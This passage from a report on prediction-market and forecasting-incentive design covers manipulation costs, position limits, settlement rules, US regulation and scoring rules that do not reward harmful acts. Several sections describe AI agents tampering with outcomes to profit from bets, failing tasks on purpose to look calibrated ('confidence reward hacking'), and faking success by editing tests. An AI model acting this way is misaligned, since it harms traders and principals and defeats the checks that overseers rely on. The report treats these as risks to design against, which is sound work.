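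AI funders might also be less prone to free-riding. Each of the 500 angry customers can reason that one contribution hardly matters. But 500 copies of the same model, given the same instructions and information, would probably make the same choice. If the copies took this into account, each would be choosing between a $50,000 prize and no prize. It is unclear whether current models would reason this way about a bounty.

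Punishment also works differently for AI agents, because the threat of prison does not deter a program and the person running it may not know what it has done. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse such acts and can keep records of everything it does, which gives the developer more control than an employer has over an engineer. These protections are much weaker when someone runs an openly available model on their own computers.

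The largest change with AI agents may be that a contract can work as a bounty without anyone intending it to. Most people who see a contract on a website outage don't read it as an offer to pay for one. An agent told to maximise its trading profit, and able to act outside the market, could search thousands of contracts for any whose outcome costs less to change than the bet would pay. The money could come from ordinary traders who misjudged the odds, or from the company that subsidised the market. In the website market, the engineer had a job to lose and might have turned down $3,912. A designer who expects AI traders should compare that sum with the lowest cost at which a program could cause an outage.

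## Setting the questions, the settlement and the trading limits

A designer doesn't always have to drop a contract that would pay someone to cause its outcome. Suppose a city's health department wants a forecast of summer air pollution. Its first draft of the contract pays $1 if the hourly pollution index at the Riverside monitor goes above 150 at any time in July. Traders put the chance at about 5%, but someone could raise it to 90% by lighting a smoky fire beside the monitor.

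### Checking a question before listing it

The department should begin by listing everyone who could change the pollution or the reading. That includes people who could light a fire, the technicians who service the monitor, and any person or AI agent able to break into the website that publishes the data. For each, the department needs to estimate what the act would cost, how far it would raise the probability, and how likely they are to get caught.

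Suppose setting the fire takes $1,000 in time and materials. If there is a 10% chance of getting caught, and the fines and legal bills would come to $40,000, the expected penalty is $4,000 and the total expected cost is $5,000. With a 2% chance, the total is $1,800. A technician who can type in a false reading might risk the penalty but spend almost nothing else. The department has to plan for the trader who could act at the lowest cost.

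Careful offenders rarely appear in the records, so an operator should use a low estimate of the chance that an offender will be caught. It can also ask a colleague to plan the cheapest way to make the contract pay out.

US regulators now expect something similar for "mention markets", which are contracts on whether a named person will say certain words, attend an event or physically interact with someone. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* (Randall, 2026) describes four factors that the CFTC's staff set out in September. The staff will consider whether legal or professional duties would deter the person from manipulating the result, whether others could pressure that person, whether the public can verify what happened, and whether the exchange has surveillance and position limits suited to the contract. The public can easily verify what was said on an earnings call,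 but this does little to prevent manipulation when a chief executive can openly read out the winning words.

### Rewriting the question

The Riverside contract is weak because one false hourly reading at one monitor can settle it. The table shows how far a Riverside reading 300 points too high would move the result under four settlement rules, if the city has 11 monitors and no one tampers with the other 10.

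| Figure that settles the contract | Effect of one false hour | Effect of a false reading all month |
|---|---|---|
| Highest hourly reading at Riverside | Up to 300 points | Up to 300 points |
| July average at Riverside | 0.4 points | 300 points |
| Mean of the 11 July averages | 0.04 points | 27 points |
| Median of the 11 July averages | At most 0.4 points, usually none | At most the gap to the next monitor |

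A short fire barely changes the monthly average. Using the median of 11 monitors protects against a longer fraud, because a trader would have to corrupt six of them to set the median at will. But if one website publishes all 11 readings, an intruder can change them together, and the extra monitors add very little protection.

Even 0.4 points can decide a contract if the average is that close to the threshold. The department could drop the threshold and pay one cent for each point of Riverside's July average. Someone with 5,000 contracts would then gain about $20 from the false hour. But the price would be a forecast of the average pollution level instead of the probability of a bad month.

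Broader questions can also miss what people wanted to know. Residents with asthma may care most about the worst hour on their own street, which a citywide average hides. Still, regulators tend to prefer broader measures. The law firm ZwillGen reports that CFTC staff thought contracts on performance over a full season were likely less vulnerable than contracts on a single athlete. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC similarly distinguished crime rates across an area, which insurers might find useful, from particular crimes, which a contract might encourage someone to commit.

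Another way to rewrite a question is to list the causes that count. The CFTC's proposal gives the example of a contract on whether Maduro is out of office by a certain date. The agency would treat this contract as involving assassination, because an assassination could settle it, but not if it paid only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death. The health department could similarly exclude readings caused by a fire within 100 metres of a monitor.

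Somebody then has to establish what caused the outcome, which may be harder than reading a thermometer or a pollution index. A coup can end in a signed resignation, and a poisoning can look like a natural death. Traders may also object to an exclusion they hadn't noticed. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a lawsuit over a contract on Khamenei's departure from office, in which the plaintiffs argue that his death should count as a departure. The exchange had settled the contract at the last traded price under its exclusion for death.

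### Fallback sources, delayed payment and voided contracts

A contract should name a second settlement source in advance and the exact condition for using it. The Riverside contract might settle on the department's corrected data 30 days after the month ends, or on a university's monitor if the department has marked more than a day of readings as invalid. If the operator chose the second source after the event, the losing traders could reasonably suspect it of choosing the winner. But even with a rule set in advance, a trader who would win on the university's figures could try to force the switch by unplugging the department's monitor.

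Waiting 30 days before paying gives meteorologists and other traders time to report a strange reading while the operator still has the money. If the operator detected half of all successful tampering in that time and confiscated the winnings, the person who lights the fire would collect 45% of the time instead of 90%. Compared with the original 5% chance, lighting the fire would add 40 cents to the expected payout per contract instead of 85.

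The delay costs honest winners some interest, about $24 for 30 days on a $5,880 payout at 5% a year. That is tolerable for a monthly contract, but the delay would seriously burden someone who trades five-minute contracts and reuses the same money all day. The operator could delay only unusually large payouts, though a careful manipulator would probably keep each win below that size.

Voiding a contract and refunding everyone can also reward tampering. A trader might have bought 5,000 Riverside contracts at 60 cents during a smoky week, before the wind changed and the price fell to 5 cents. The contracts would now be worth $250, but a refund would return $3,000. The trader could therefore gain $2,750 by leaving obvious evidence of a fire beside the monitor so that the operator voids the contract. Replacing the bad reading with one from an independent source is usually better, but the operator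 may have to void the contract if no good replacement exists.

Each of these clauses gives traders something else to dispute. The CFTC's June proposal counts ambiguous or overly complex settlement terms against contracts on sensitive subjects such as war and crime. If a question needs several pages of exceptions to make it safe, the operator should probably reject it.

### Deriving a position limit

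Suppose the department keeps its original question because residents want a forecast of the worst hour. It can still limit how many contracts each trader holds. The fire costs $5,000, including expected penalties, and raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90. By the break-even condition, it pays only if

number of contracts × (0.90 − 0.05) > $5,000.

Above 5,882 contracts, the fire would add more to the trader's expected payout than it costs. At a limit of 5,880, it would add $4,998, just less than the estimated cost of $5,000. In practice the department would want a wider margin, since the $5,000 is a guess. If the fire costs only $1,800, the limit has to be below 2,118.

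The limit should apply to the number of contracts, because a limit on the money staked lets customers buy far more contracts on unlikely events. At 5 cents each, 5,880 contracts cost only $294. If an exchange let each customer stake $1,000, a customer could buy 20,000 contracts at that price, and the fire would add $17,000 to the expected payout.

The limit depends on the probability, so both will move during the month. But no act can raise a probability by more than 1, so a limit of one contract per dollar of the act's cost is safe at any price. For a $5,000 act, the limit is 5,000 contracts. The operator should do the same calculation for bets against the event, since covering the monitor might be even cheaper.

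Position limits also reduce the reward for honest research. A meteorologist who discovers that a large fire upwind has raised the chance to 90% can make at most $4,998 under the limit, so nobody would spend $6,000 on a study to find that out. The department could allow larger positions if it made tampering more expensive, for example by putting a camera and a locked fence around the monitor.

### Many accounts and related contracts

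The calculation assumes that the limit applies to a person's total holdings across all accounts. If it applied to each account separately, an arsonist with two accounts could hold 11,760 contracts, and the fire would add $9,996 to the expected payout, nearly twice what it costs. With 50 accounts, it would add $249,900.

The operator could divide the limit by the largest number of accounts it thinks one person might control. If that number were 50, each account could hold 117 contracts. A trader who correctly believed that the chance was 10% when the price was 5% would then expect to make less than $6, so few people would bother with research.

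An automated market maker is a better defence in a small market. Under the logarithmic rule, the arsonist can buy only about 5.14 × b contracts as the price rises from 5% to 90%, where b sets the stakes. If b is $1,140, that is about 5,860 contracts, whether the arsonist uses one account or 50. The protection weakens if other traders push the price back down, because the arsonist can then buy more at the lower price.

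Related contracts cause the same trouble. Suppose a trader holds 4,000 Riverside contracts and, on another exchange, 3,000 contracts on whether the index will pass 150 in July or August. The fire would raise the chance of the second event from, say, 12% to 91%. The total gain would be

4,000 × $0.85 + 3,000 × $0.79 = $5,770.

Each position is below 5,880 contracts, but together they make the fire profitable. Shares in a company that sells air filters would add to the gain. An operator can combine related contracts on its own exchange fairly easily, but it can see positions elsewhere only if the trader, the other exchange or a regulator discloses them.

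### Identity checks for AI agents and their owners

US-regulated exchanges will soon have to collect identity data. This is a good start, but a verified name doesn't show who else uses the same software or what that software can do.

For an AI agent, the exchange would need to know who owns the account, who receives the profits and who can change the agent's instructions, since these may be different people. It would also need to know which other accounts the same person or program directs, so it can apply one limit to all of them. Finally, it would need a list of the agent's tools and passwords, and someone who can stop the agent and produce its records.

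Suppose 50 customers of one trading app all use the app's agent. They are real people with separate money, and each passes an identity check. If the company's software chooses their trades and can also act outside the market, the 50 accounts together are as dangerous as 50 accounts held by one trader. A shared trading limit would address that danger, but it would also penalise customers of a popular app whose agents only trade.

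Existing US law gives only partial guidance. The CFTC's Regulation 150.4, which covers limits on commodities such as wheat and crude oil, combines accounts under common control and treats people who trade under an express or implied agreement as one trader. It is unclear whether a court would find an agreement among 50 copies of a model that make the same choice without communicating.

An exchange also can't easily verify an owner's list of tools. A tournament organiser can instead require entrants to submit their programs and run them on a computer that can't send email or publish anything. That would exclude agents that depend on outside services, and some of the best forecasters may be among them.

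### Who may trade

People who maintain the monitor, publish its readings or decide disputes about the Riverside contract should not trade it. They have a lot of power to change the payout, and they probably don't know much more about pollution than the department already publishes.

The choice is harder when the same people have both knowledge and influence, as engineers on a software project do. One option is to give each role its own limit. If an engineer values a weekend of her time at $300, and working through it would raise the chance of meeting the deadline by 15 percentage points, she could hold just under 2,000 contracts without the bet making the work worthwhile. The manager who can cancel the project should have a much lower limit or none at all. Another option is to pay insiders a flat fee for their forecasts, which removes their incentive to interfere but also their financial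 reason to be careful.

Sometimes a ban leaves no informed traders. The CFTC's proposal gives the examples of where a military attack will occur and which calls a referee will make. The people who know usually have duties that bar them from trading, and others may have no basis for a view. The price then provides little information, so there is little reason to list the question.

A ban like Kalshi's on traders who can influence an event's outcome is hard to apply to an AI agent that had no such influence when it opened its account but could gain it by finding a password.

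A barred insider can also ask a friend to trade. In September, CFTC staff suggested, among other measures, that exchanges use public disclosure records to identify known insiders. Those records are unlikely to identify a technician's roommate, though they might identify a senator's spouse.

### US market rules in December 2026

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, registered exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". An exchange can certify for itself that a new contract meets this standard. The duty doesn't cover forecasting tournaments that take no bets, so their organizers have to write their own version.

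CFTC staff reminded exchanges of this duty in a March advisory, which Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026) reproduces in part. The staff listed contracts that might carry a higher risk, including those on players' injuries, fights and referees' decisions, and more generally those that depend on one person or a small group. According to the news site InGame, registered exchanges were not offering trades on the sports actions the staff listed. But contracts that depend on a few people make up a significant share of political markets, as the National Law Review points out, so exchanges would lose a lot of business if they rejected all of them.

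The September advisory is stricter. Staff now presume that mention markets are susceptible to manipulation, and an exchange has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Randall notes that the advisory neither bans these contracts nor creates new legal obligations.

The CFTC's final rule of 4 December covers only contracts that involve war, assassination or another activity named in the statute. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule keeps the June proposal's test of what "involve" means and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. The Riverside contract would normally fall outside this rule, but an exchange listing it would still have to ensure that nobody could easily manipulate it.

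Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, criticizes the agency's approach, accusing industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the Act and burdening themselves with red tape. The CFTC has defended letting exchanges list contracts that are in strong demand, arguing in part that a ban would push trading to less supervised foreign markets. The agency and the states also disagree about who has authority over these contracts. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes a proposal to codify the agency's view that the states have none.

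Exchanges do much of the policing. Their duties include monitoring trades in real time, investigating anomalies and disciplining offenders, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* describes two early cases in which a platform accused traders of misusing private information.

The CFTC's settlement with George Santos was its first in a case alleging manipulation of a prediction market. Santos had posted misleading statements, so the case is a weaker precedent for pursuing someone who silently changes an outcome and may not have misled anyone.

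In remarks to Congress in April, the CFTC's chairman, Selig (2026), warned anyone who commits fraud, manipulation or insider trading in its markets that "we will find you". Finding them will take staff, but Randall reports that a former enforcement director put the division's headcount at under 100, and that US prediction markets listed more than 1,600 event contracts by 2025. An operator estimating the chance that such a trader will be caught should therefore rely mainly on its own surveillance.

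### When an AI agent trades and acts

If an owner tells an agent to buy Riverside contracts and then falsify the monitor's data, the owner is probably liable, much as if they had used any other program. The law is much less clear if the owner asked only for a good return and the agent tampered with the data without being told to. No US court appears to have decided such a case.

The Commodity Exchange Act makes people and companies responsible for what an "agent, or other person" does for them within the scope of the job. Congress wrote that for human agents, and software is not a legal person, so the provision may not cover an AI agent. A court could instead treat the agent as the owner's tool, but it would still have to decide what the owner intended. Price manipulation under the Act generally requires a specific intent to create a false price. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, requires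 some kind of fraud or deception but also covers recklessness, which might include giving an agent a trading account and broad computer access after warnings that it had cheated before.

The model's developer would be liable for helping someone else break the Act only if it did so wilfully, which is hard to show if it didn't know about the trades. A developer that had seen the same behaviour in testing and sold the agent for trading anyway would have a weaker defence. The agent's owner or developer could also face claims under other laws, such as those on computer intrusion and negligence, and these may matter more to the owner of the damaged monitor than any trading rule.

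An exchange can act through its own terms without waiting for the courts. The terms can make account holders responsible for anything their agents do to affect an outcome, and let the exchange withhold winnings without proving intent. Some honest owners would then lose money because of a fault in software they bought. The exchange also needs to act before it pays, because it is unlikely to recover winnings from an anonymous wallet that has already been emptied.

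## Designing payments that do not reward harmful acts

A position limit keeps the profit from a harmful act below its cost. A payment rule can remove the profit entirely. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such a rule principal-aligned. The principal is the person or body that requests and pays for the forecast. Under a principal-aligned rule, the forecaster never gains by making things worse for the principal. The payment depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so the principal doesn't need to watch what anyone does.

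### A bonus when the harm does not happen

Suppose a company asks a technician for the probability p that its website will go down on Friday. It charges her $1,000 × (1 − p)² if the site goes down and $1,000 × p² if it stays up. If the true probability is q, an honest forecast costs her $1,000 × q(1 − q) on average, which is $210 when q is 70%. She can avoid paying anything by forecasting 100% and taking the site down herself.

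Now the company adds a bonus of $1,000 if the site stays up. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so honesty is still her best policy. Her expected payment, in thousands of dollars, becomes

(1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)²,

which falls whenever q rises.

| True chance of an outage | Score alone | With a $500 bonus | With a $1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$20 | $470 | $960 |
| 50% | −$250 | $0 | $250 |
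| 70% | −$210 | −$60 | $90 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A $500 bonus is too small, because when the chance of an outage is 70%, she would still expect to earn more by making it certain. The $1,000 bonus also works after she has submitted a forecast she can't revise. Whatever probability p she reported for an outage, she receives $2,000 × (1 − p) more if the site stays up than if it goes down.

The company could offer a smaller bonus if it knew that an outage was unlikely. If q is the probability of an outage, causing one saves her an average charge of q(1 − q) times the stakes, but she gives up a 1 − q chance of receiving the bonus. A bonus of q times the stakes is therefore just enough to deter her. At 2%, that is $20. But if she has learned that hackers will probably attack on Friday and puts the chance of an outage at 90%, the company needs to offer $900. The company asked her because it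 didn't know the probability, so it should offer the full $1,000.

Traders under a market scoring rule need a larger bonus because they earn most from surprises. With the same stakes and a price of 2%, the bonus has to be $1,960.

The bonus also makes it more tempting to hide an outage. If the technician forecast 2% and the site then goes down, she would gain $960 by getting the outage recorded as planned maintenance if there were no bonus, and $1,960 with the bonus. The company should therefore take the result from a monitoring service whose records she can't edit.

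### Why the logarithmic score needs a cap

Suppose the company uses the logarithmic score instead. With a bonus B if the site stays up, the expected payment of an honest forecaster changes with q at the rate

ln(q / (1 − q)) − B.

This is positive once q is close enough to 1, so no finite bonus B completely removes the incentive to raise the probability. Raising it increases the agent's expected payment once the probability is above 73% with a bonus of 1, or above 99.3% with a bonus of 5.

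If the company refuses forecasts above 99%, a bonus of ln 99, or about 4.6, is enough. With stakes of $1,000, that is $4,595. A cap of 99.9% raises the bonus to $6,907. With a cap, a forecaster who is nearly certain of an outage can't say so.

How much this matters depends on whether the technician can revise her forecast. If she can, then with a $5,000 bonus and no cap, she can gain at most $6.72 by making the outage certain, which is unlikely to tempt anyone. But suppose she has submitted 99.9%, can't change it, and then learns that the hackers have called off their attack. She would be $1,907 better off if the site went down.

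### The general form

Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. Let u be the value of each outcome to the principal and U the expected value according to the forecast. An honest forecaster's expected payment must depend on U alone. If two situations with the same U paid different amounts, the forecaster could gain by moving from the worse-paid one to something very close to the better-paid one but slightly worse for the principal. So the expected payment is some function g(U), which must never fall as U rises. It must also be convex, as for every proper scoring rule. The payment when an outcome worth u occurs is then

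g(U) + g′(U) × (u − U),

where g′ is the slope of g. For the website, let u be 1 if it stays up and 0 if it goes down, and let g(U) = U². The formula then gives exactly the Brier payment with a bonus of 1.

When there are more than two outcomes, this protection leaves the principal with a less detailed forecast. Under such a rule, a 10% chance of losing $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 million count as the same forecast, because the expected loss is $100,000 in both cases. A forecaster therefore has no financial reason to tell the principal which one it faces. Shi and colleagues find that a wider range of rules is available when forecasters can take only certain actions.

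### Why the cost grows with the number of forecasters

Suppose a company wants forecasts from 100 employees, each of whom could take the website down. If they split a single $1,000 bonus for avoiding an outage, each gets only $10. An employee who puts the chance of an outage at 70% would gain $210 on the forecast by making it certain, and would give up only $3 of expected bonus. The company therefore has to offer the full $1,000 bonus to each person who could cause an outage. On an ordinary Friday, with a 2% chance of an outage, it would pay each employee about $960, or $96,000 in total. A market scoring rule with the same stakes, opened at 50%, could never cost the company more than $250, however many people traded.

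Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one without the guarantee that it won't reward harmful acts.

The comparison has to hold fixed how much each forecaster gains from being careful, since anyone can cut costs by paying people almost nothing. *Erratum to: Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009) corrects the definition of this gain. A rule provides incentive c if, for any answer a lazy forecaster might always give, there is some true probability at which honesty pays at least c more. The $1,000 Brier payment provides an incentive of $250, because someone who always answers 50% can lose up to that much by not looking into the question. If the company gave each of the 100 employees a $10 score and a $10 bonus, the total would return to about $960, but the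 incentive would be only $2.50 each.

The company would do better to ask three or four technicians than all 100. It could also count money it already pays for keeping the site up, such as an annual bonus, as long as an outage would reduce it.

### Incentives from outside the market

Ordinary pay can sometimes replace the bonus. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees, Alice and Bob, who work on a project for two weeks and trade on whether it will succeed. Each week they choose whether to work hard, which raises the chance of success and also leaves them better or worse off outside the market. The market uses a quadratic scoring rule.

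If the outside reward for hard work is large enough, both work hard every week, as they would have without the market. If they have equal influence on the project and the market pays $500 for correctly moving the price from 50% to 100%, the reward has to exceed $125 a week. When hard work is a burden instead, in the model both loaf and correctly forecast failure, at least if the burden is heavy enough and Alice has less than a third of the influence. The market hasn't led anyone to loaf in that case, but the project still fails.

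The problem arises when agents neither benefit from effort nor find it a burden. In one example, the market opens at 75%. Alice slacks off for both weeks while Bob works hard, and neither reports honestly. The final price is about 81%, although their efforts give the project only a 50% chance.

This is encouraging for a company that pays its staff well for good work, but the model assumes that the manager sees and rewards effort immediately. The colleague who reviews code slowly because he has bet on a late project loses nothing if the manager can't tell. Di and colleagues extend the result for rewarded effort to four rounds, but call their simulations of longer projects inconclusive. They also assume that hard work is either rewarding for both employees or costly for both.

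Outside interests can also work against the principal, and larger payments for accuracy then reduce exaggeration without eliminating it. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider experts who care about a decision that depends on their forecasts. For example, a city asks a climate scientist about flood risk and will spend more on barriers if the risk is high. Suppose the city pays her by the Brier score with stakes of $10,000, and her ties to a construction firm earn her $20 for each percentage point she adds to the forecast. Exaggerating the probability by e gains her $2,000 × e and costs her an expected $10,000 × e², so her best choice is to add ten points. Doubling the stakes reduces this to five. Some exaggeration remains profitable at any stakes, because a small enough one gains her more than it costs.

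Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget eliminates this kind of manipulation if the decision responds to the forecasts at all. Asking more experts reduces it, since each has less influence. If the outside interest is a bribe, a large enough budget can eliminate the manipulation by making the bribe cost more than the decision is worth to the briber.

### Forecasting one's own work

People often know the most about their own tasks, and they can most easily change how those tasks turn out. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker and a manager who forecast how many days a task will take. Suppose the manager forecasts six days but the worker could finish in four. A charge equal to the squared error of the manager's forecast would be 4 if the worker finished on day four and zero if the worker waited until day six.

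One of their solutions amounts to adding a bonus equal to the square of the number of days left before the limit. Finishing on day four then earns 36 − 4 = 32, while waiting until day six earns 16. Paying both the worker and the manager this way stops them from colluding on an easy target. If they agreed to forecast ten days and used all ten, the forecast would be perfect, but each would earn nothing.

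The problem came from a scoring system at IBM. From 2009, its "Blue Sheets" recorded the manager's forecast of the effort a task required alongside the actual completion time, and the company recognised the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues found that the system did not guarantee honest forecasts or best effort. The data contained some evidence that workers and managers were colluding, though much of the information was self-reported.

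An AI agent that forecasts its own success has a similar way to cheat, because it can usually fail whenever it likes. Suppose it would complete a task with probability 0.7 if it tried. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt costs it 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, while forecasting failure and then failing on purpose costs nothing. With a reward R for success, trying pays more only if

0.7R − 0.21 > 0,

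so R must exceed 0.3. For a task with success probability s, R must exceed 1 − s, which is 0.9 when the agent has a 10% chance. A reward of 1 is therefore enough for any task the agent has some chance of completing, and its expected payment for an honest attempt is s². This is the website calculation again, with success in place of the site staying up.

Under the logarithmic score, the reward would have to exceed 0.87 for the first task and 3.25 for the second. At a 1% chance of success it would have to exceed 5.6, and this minimum grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

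Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove both results in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for language models that answer a question and state their confidence. In this setting, the equivalent of sabotage is a deliberately wrong answer. They also trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Trained with the Brier score and a reward of 1 for correctness, the model became much better at judging its own answers without learning to get them wrong. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and it answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0%.

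A reward of 1 still gives an agent very little reason to attempt hard tasks. If it has a 5% chance of success, an honest attempt earns only 0.0025 more on average than giving up. Suppose the agent also loses 0.05 for trying, perhaps to account for computing time. It would then do better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success was below about 22%. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) proposes a formula that gives at least 1 for every correct answer and at most zero for every wrong one, so a correct answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one, even when the agent has no confidence.

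*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows experimentally that models trained with some combinations of rewards learn to fail in this way, answering wrongly so that their confidence looks well judged. The paper calls this "confidence reward hacking" and gives conditions that prevent it.

The same approach can be used with agents that act over many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent on simulated household tasks and asked it at every step how likely it was to eventually succeed. The reward gave equal weight to success and the Brier score, as in the formula above. The gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. This helps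 anyone deciding when to take over from the agent, but it also means that the agent can tell which tasks are hardly worth attempting.

Bacon and colleagues show that if a team forecasts several times during a task and is paid its average score, it can raise its average by submitting many forecasts just before it finishes, when it is almost certain of the answer. If forecasts are due at fixed times, the team may slow down its work to fit in another one. A reward for success also gives an AI agent a reason to fake success, for example by editing the tests that check its work.

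### Tournament prizes

The bonus calculation assumes that the organiser pays forecasters according to score rather than rank. Sempere and Lawsen pointed out in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, which encourages contestants to distort their forecasts. Suppose 11 people forecast five unrelated events that each have a 70% chance, and the best total Brier score wins the whole prize. If they all honestly say 70%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of winning. If one contestant instead says 100% for every event, she wins if all five happen, which has a 17% chance. Her expected Brier score is worse than everyone else's, but she has nearly doubled her chance of winning.

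Rank-based prizes also discourage contestants from sharing what they know. The first round of a $50,000 tournament on AI progress drew few comments, and the organisers then began requiring each participant to publish at least three. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially when there was prize money.

Tournament prizes can also make harmful acts very profitable. In a $50,000 tournament with one question, ten rivals might all give a harmful event a 5% chance. A contestant who agrees with them can expect about $4,500 from sharing first place. If she instead forecasts 100% and causes the event, she wins the full $50,000. To remove her incentive, the organiser would have to offer every contestant who could cause the event a bonus of nearly $48,000 if it didn't happen.

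A lottery is a better way to award a single prize. If each contestant's score is 1 minus the Brier charge, the organiser can set the chance of winning at

(1 + own score − average score of the others) / number of contestants.

Honest forecasts maximise this chance of winning, because it rises in proportion to the contestant's own score. In the example, causing the event would raise the contestant's chance from 9% to 17%, a gain worth about $4,100 instead of $45,500. However, luck largely decides who wins, so skilled forecasters may not bother to enter.

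Since 2021, AI has made it much cheaper to enter a tournament many times. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. Someone who enters 32 programs, each completely certain of a different combination, is sure to have one perfect score and can win a rank-based prize without knowing anything about the questions. Metaculus has already run twice that many bots in one tournament. Nobody could cover every combination in a tournament with hundreds of questions, but an owner with many entries could still take more gambles than an honest contestant. The lottery also needs a limit on entries, because each entry has its own chance of winning.

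### When the principal does not know what it wants

A bonus can only protect the principal's interests if the designer knows what they are. For a yes-or-no question, the designer only needs to know which answer is worse. The company can offer the technician $1,000 for avoiding an outage without deciding how bad one would be. With three or more outcomes, it needs to know their relative values, because the payment depends on U.

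Sometimes the principal doesn't know which outcome is worse. Suppose a board asks an executive to forecast whether a merger will go through, but hasn't decided whether the merger is a good idea. A bonus for completing it would reward the executive for forcing through a bad deal, and a bonus for abandoning it would reward obstructing a good one. To avoid both incentives, the board would have to make the expected payment the same at every probability of completion. But then the executive would have no financial reason to forecast accurately.

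Shi and colleagues extend their model to principals whose preferences are uncertain, and find a similar increase in cost. When AI forecasters answer questions on many subjects, writing down the value of every outcome may be impractical. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) calls this a famously difficult part of AI alignment and uses scores that treat all outcomes alike, so nobody has to rank them.

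## Handling forecasts and prices that change the outcome once published

A payment rule can stop a forecaster from gaining from harmful acts. But even a forecaster with no passwords, tools or trading account may change an event by publishing a number that people act on. The designer then has to work out how readers will respond, as well as what the forecaster might do.

### The response function and its fixed points

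The response function f gives the probability of an event after a forecast of it is published. If a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, f(p) is the probability of a run once depositors have read the forecast. A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, meaning f(p) = p.

People can make a forecast more or less accurate by acting on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. A lender that predicts a default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students, and hope the predictions turn out to be wrong.

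In the bank-run example from the start of the report, Oesterheld and colleagues use the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The published forecast equals the chance of a bank run that it produces at three fixed points: 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance. If the newspaper first publishes 55% and then keeps revising its forecast to match the chance that the last one produced, the forecast will drift down to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast will drift up to 90%. A ten-point difference in the first forecast therefore decides whether the bank will probably survive.

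The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both the 10% and the 90% fixed points, and 0.24 at 60%. Any other scoring rule that treats "run" and "no run" symmetrically also gives the 10% and 90% fixed points equal expected scores.

A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point, but a discontinuous one may have none. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents a large outbreak and one always occurs without it, every possible forecast is wrong.

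### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

The performatively optimal forecast is the one with the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Consider a simpler bank with a single fixed point at 60%, where each point added to the forecast adds 0.4 points to the chance of a run:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (p − 0.6).

A forecaster who receives the $100 Brier payment expects $76 from publishing 60%, which is accurate. If she publishes 80% instead, the chance of a run rises to 68%. Being 12 points off costs her $1.44, but the outcome is now easier to predict, so the charge for uncertainty falls from $24 to $21.76. She now expects $76.80, the most any forecast can earn, so the payment rewards her for overstating the chance of a run and making one more likely.

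The result is worse with three fixed points, because the forecaster can get the best expected score by making a run likely. Forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, but publishing 100% does better than either, with a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected penalty of 0.054. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, which produces about an 8% chance of a run and an expected penalty of 0.078. The Brier score therefore gives the forecaster an incentive to cause a run here, even though it treats the two outcomes alike.

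The bonus from the previous section would reverse that preference. If the newspaper adds $100 when there is no run, the forecaster does best by publishing about 2%. But the real chance of a run is still about 8%, so the bonus removes the reward for causing a run without making the forecast accurate.

Changing to another scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are response functions whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point of a randomly drawn smooth response function. A fixed point at exactly 50% can be an exception under the Brier score, because a small change in the event's probability then doesn't change the forecaster's expected score.

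### Limiting the error

The error depends on three things: how strongly readers respond, how much better off the forecaster is under one outcome than the other, and how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of the response function. In the simpler bank example, the limit is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points, which is exactly the error that the forecaster makes. An operator can use the bound as a margin of error. If the forecast is 80% and the operator is confident that the slope is no more than 0.4, the true chance lies between 68% and 92%.

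The logarithmic score does somewhat better in this example. The forecaster publishes about 73%, and the chance of a run becomes about 65%. The worst-case error is about 0.22 × L under the logarithmic score and 0.5 × L under the Brier score.

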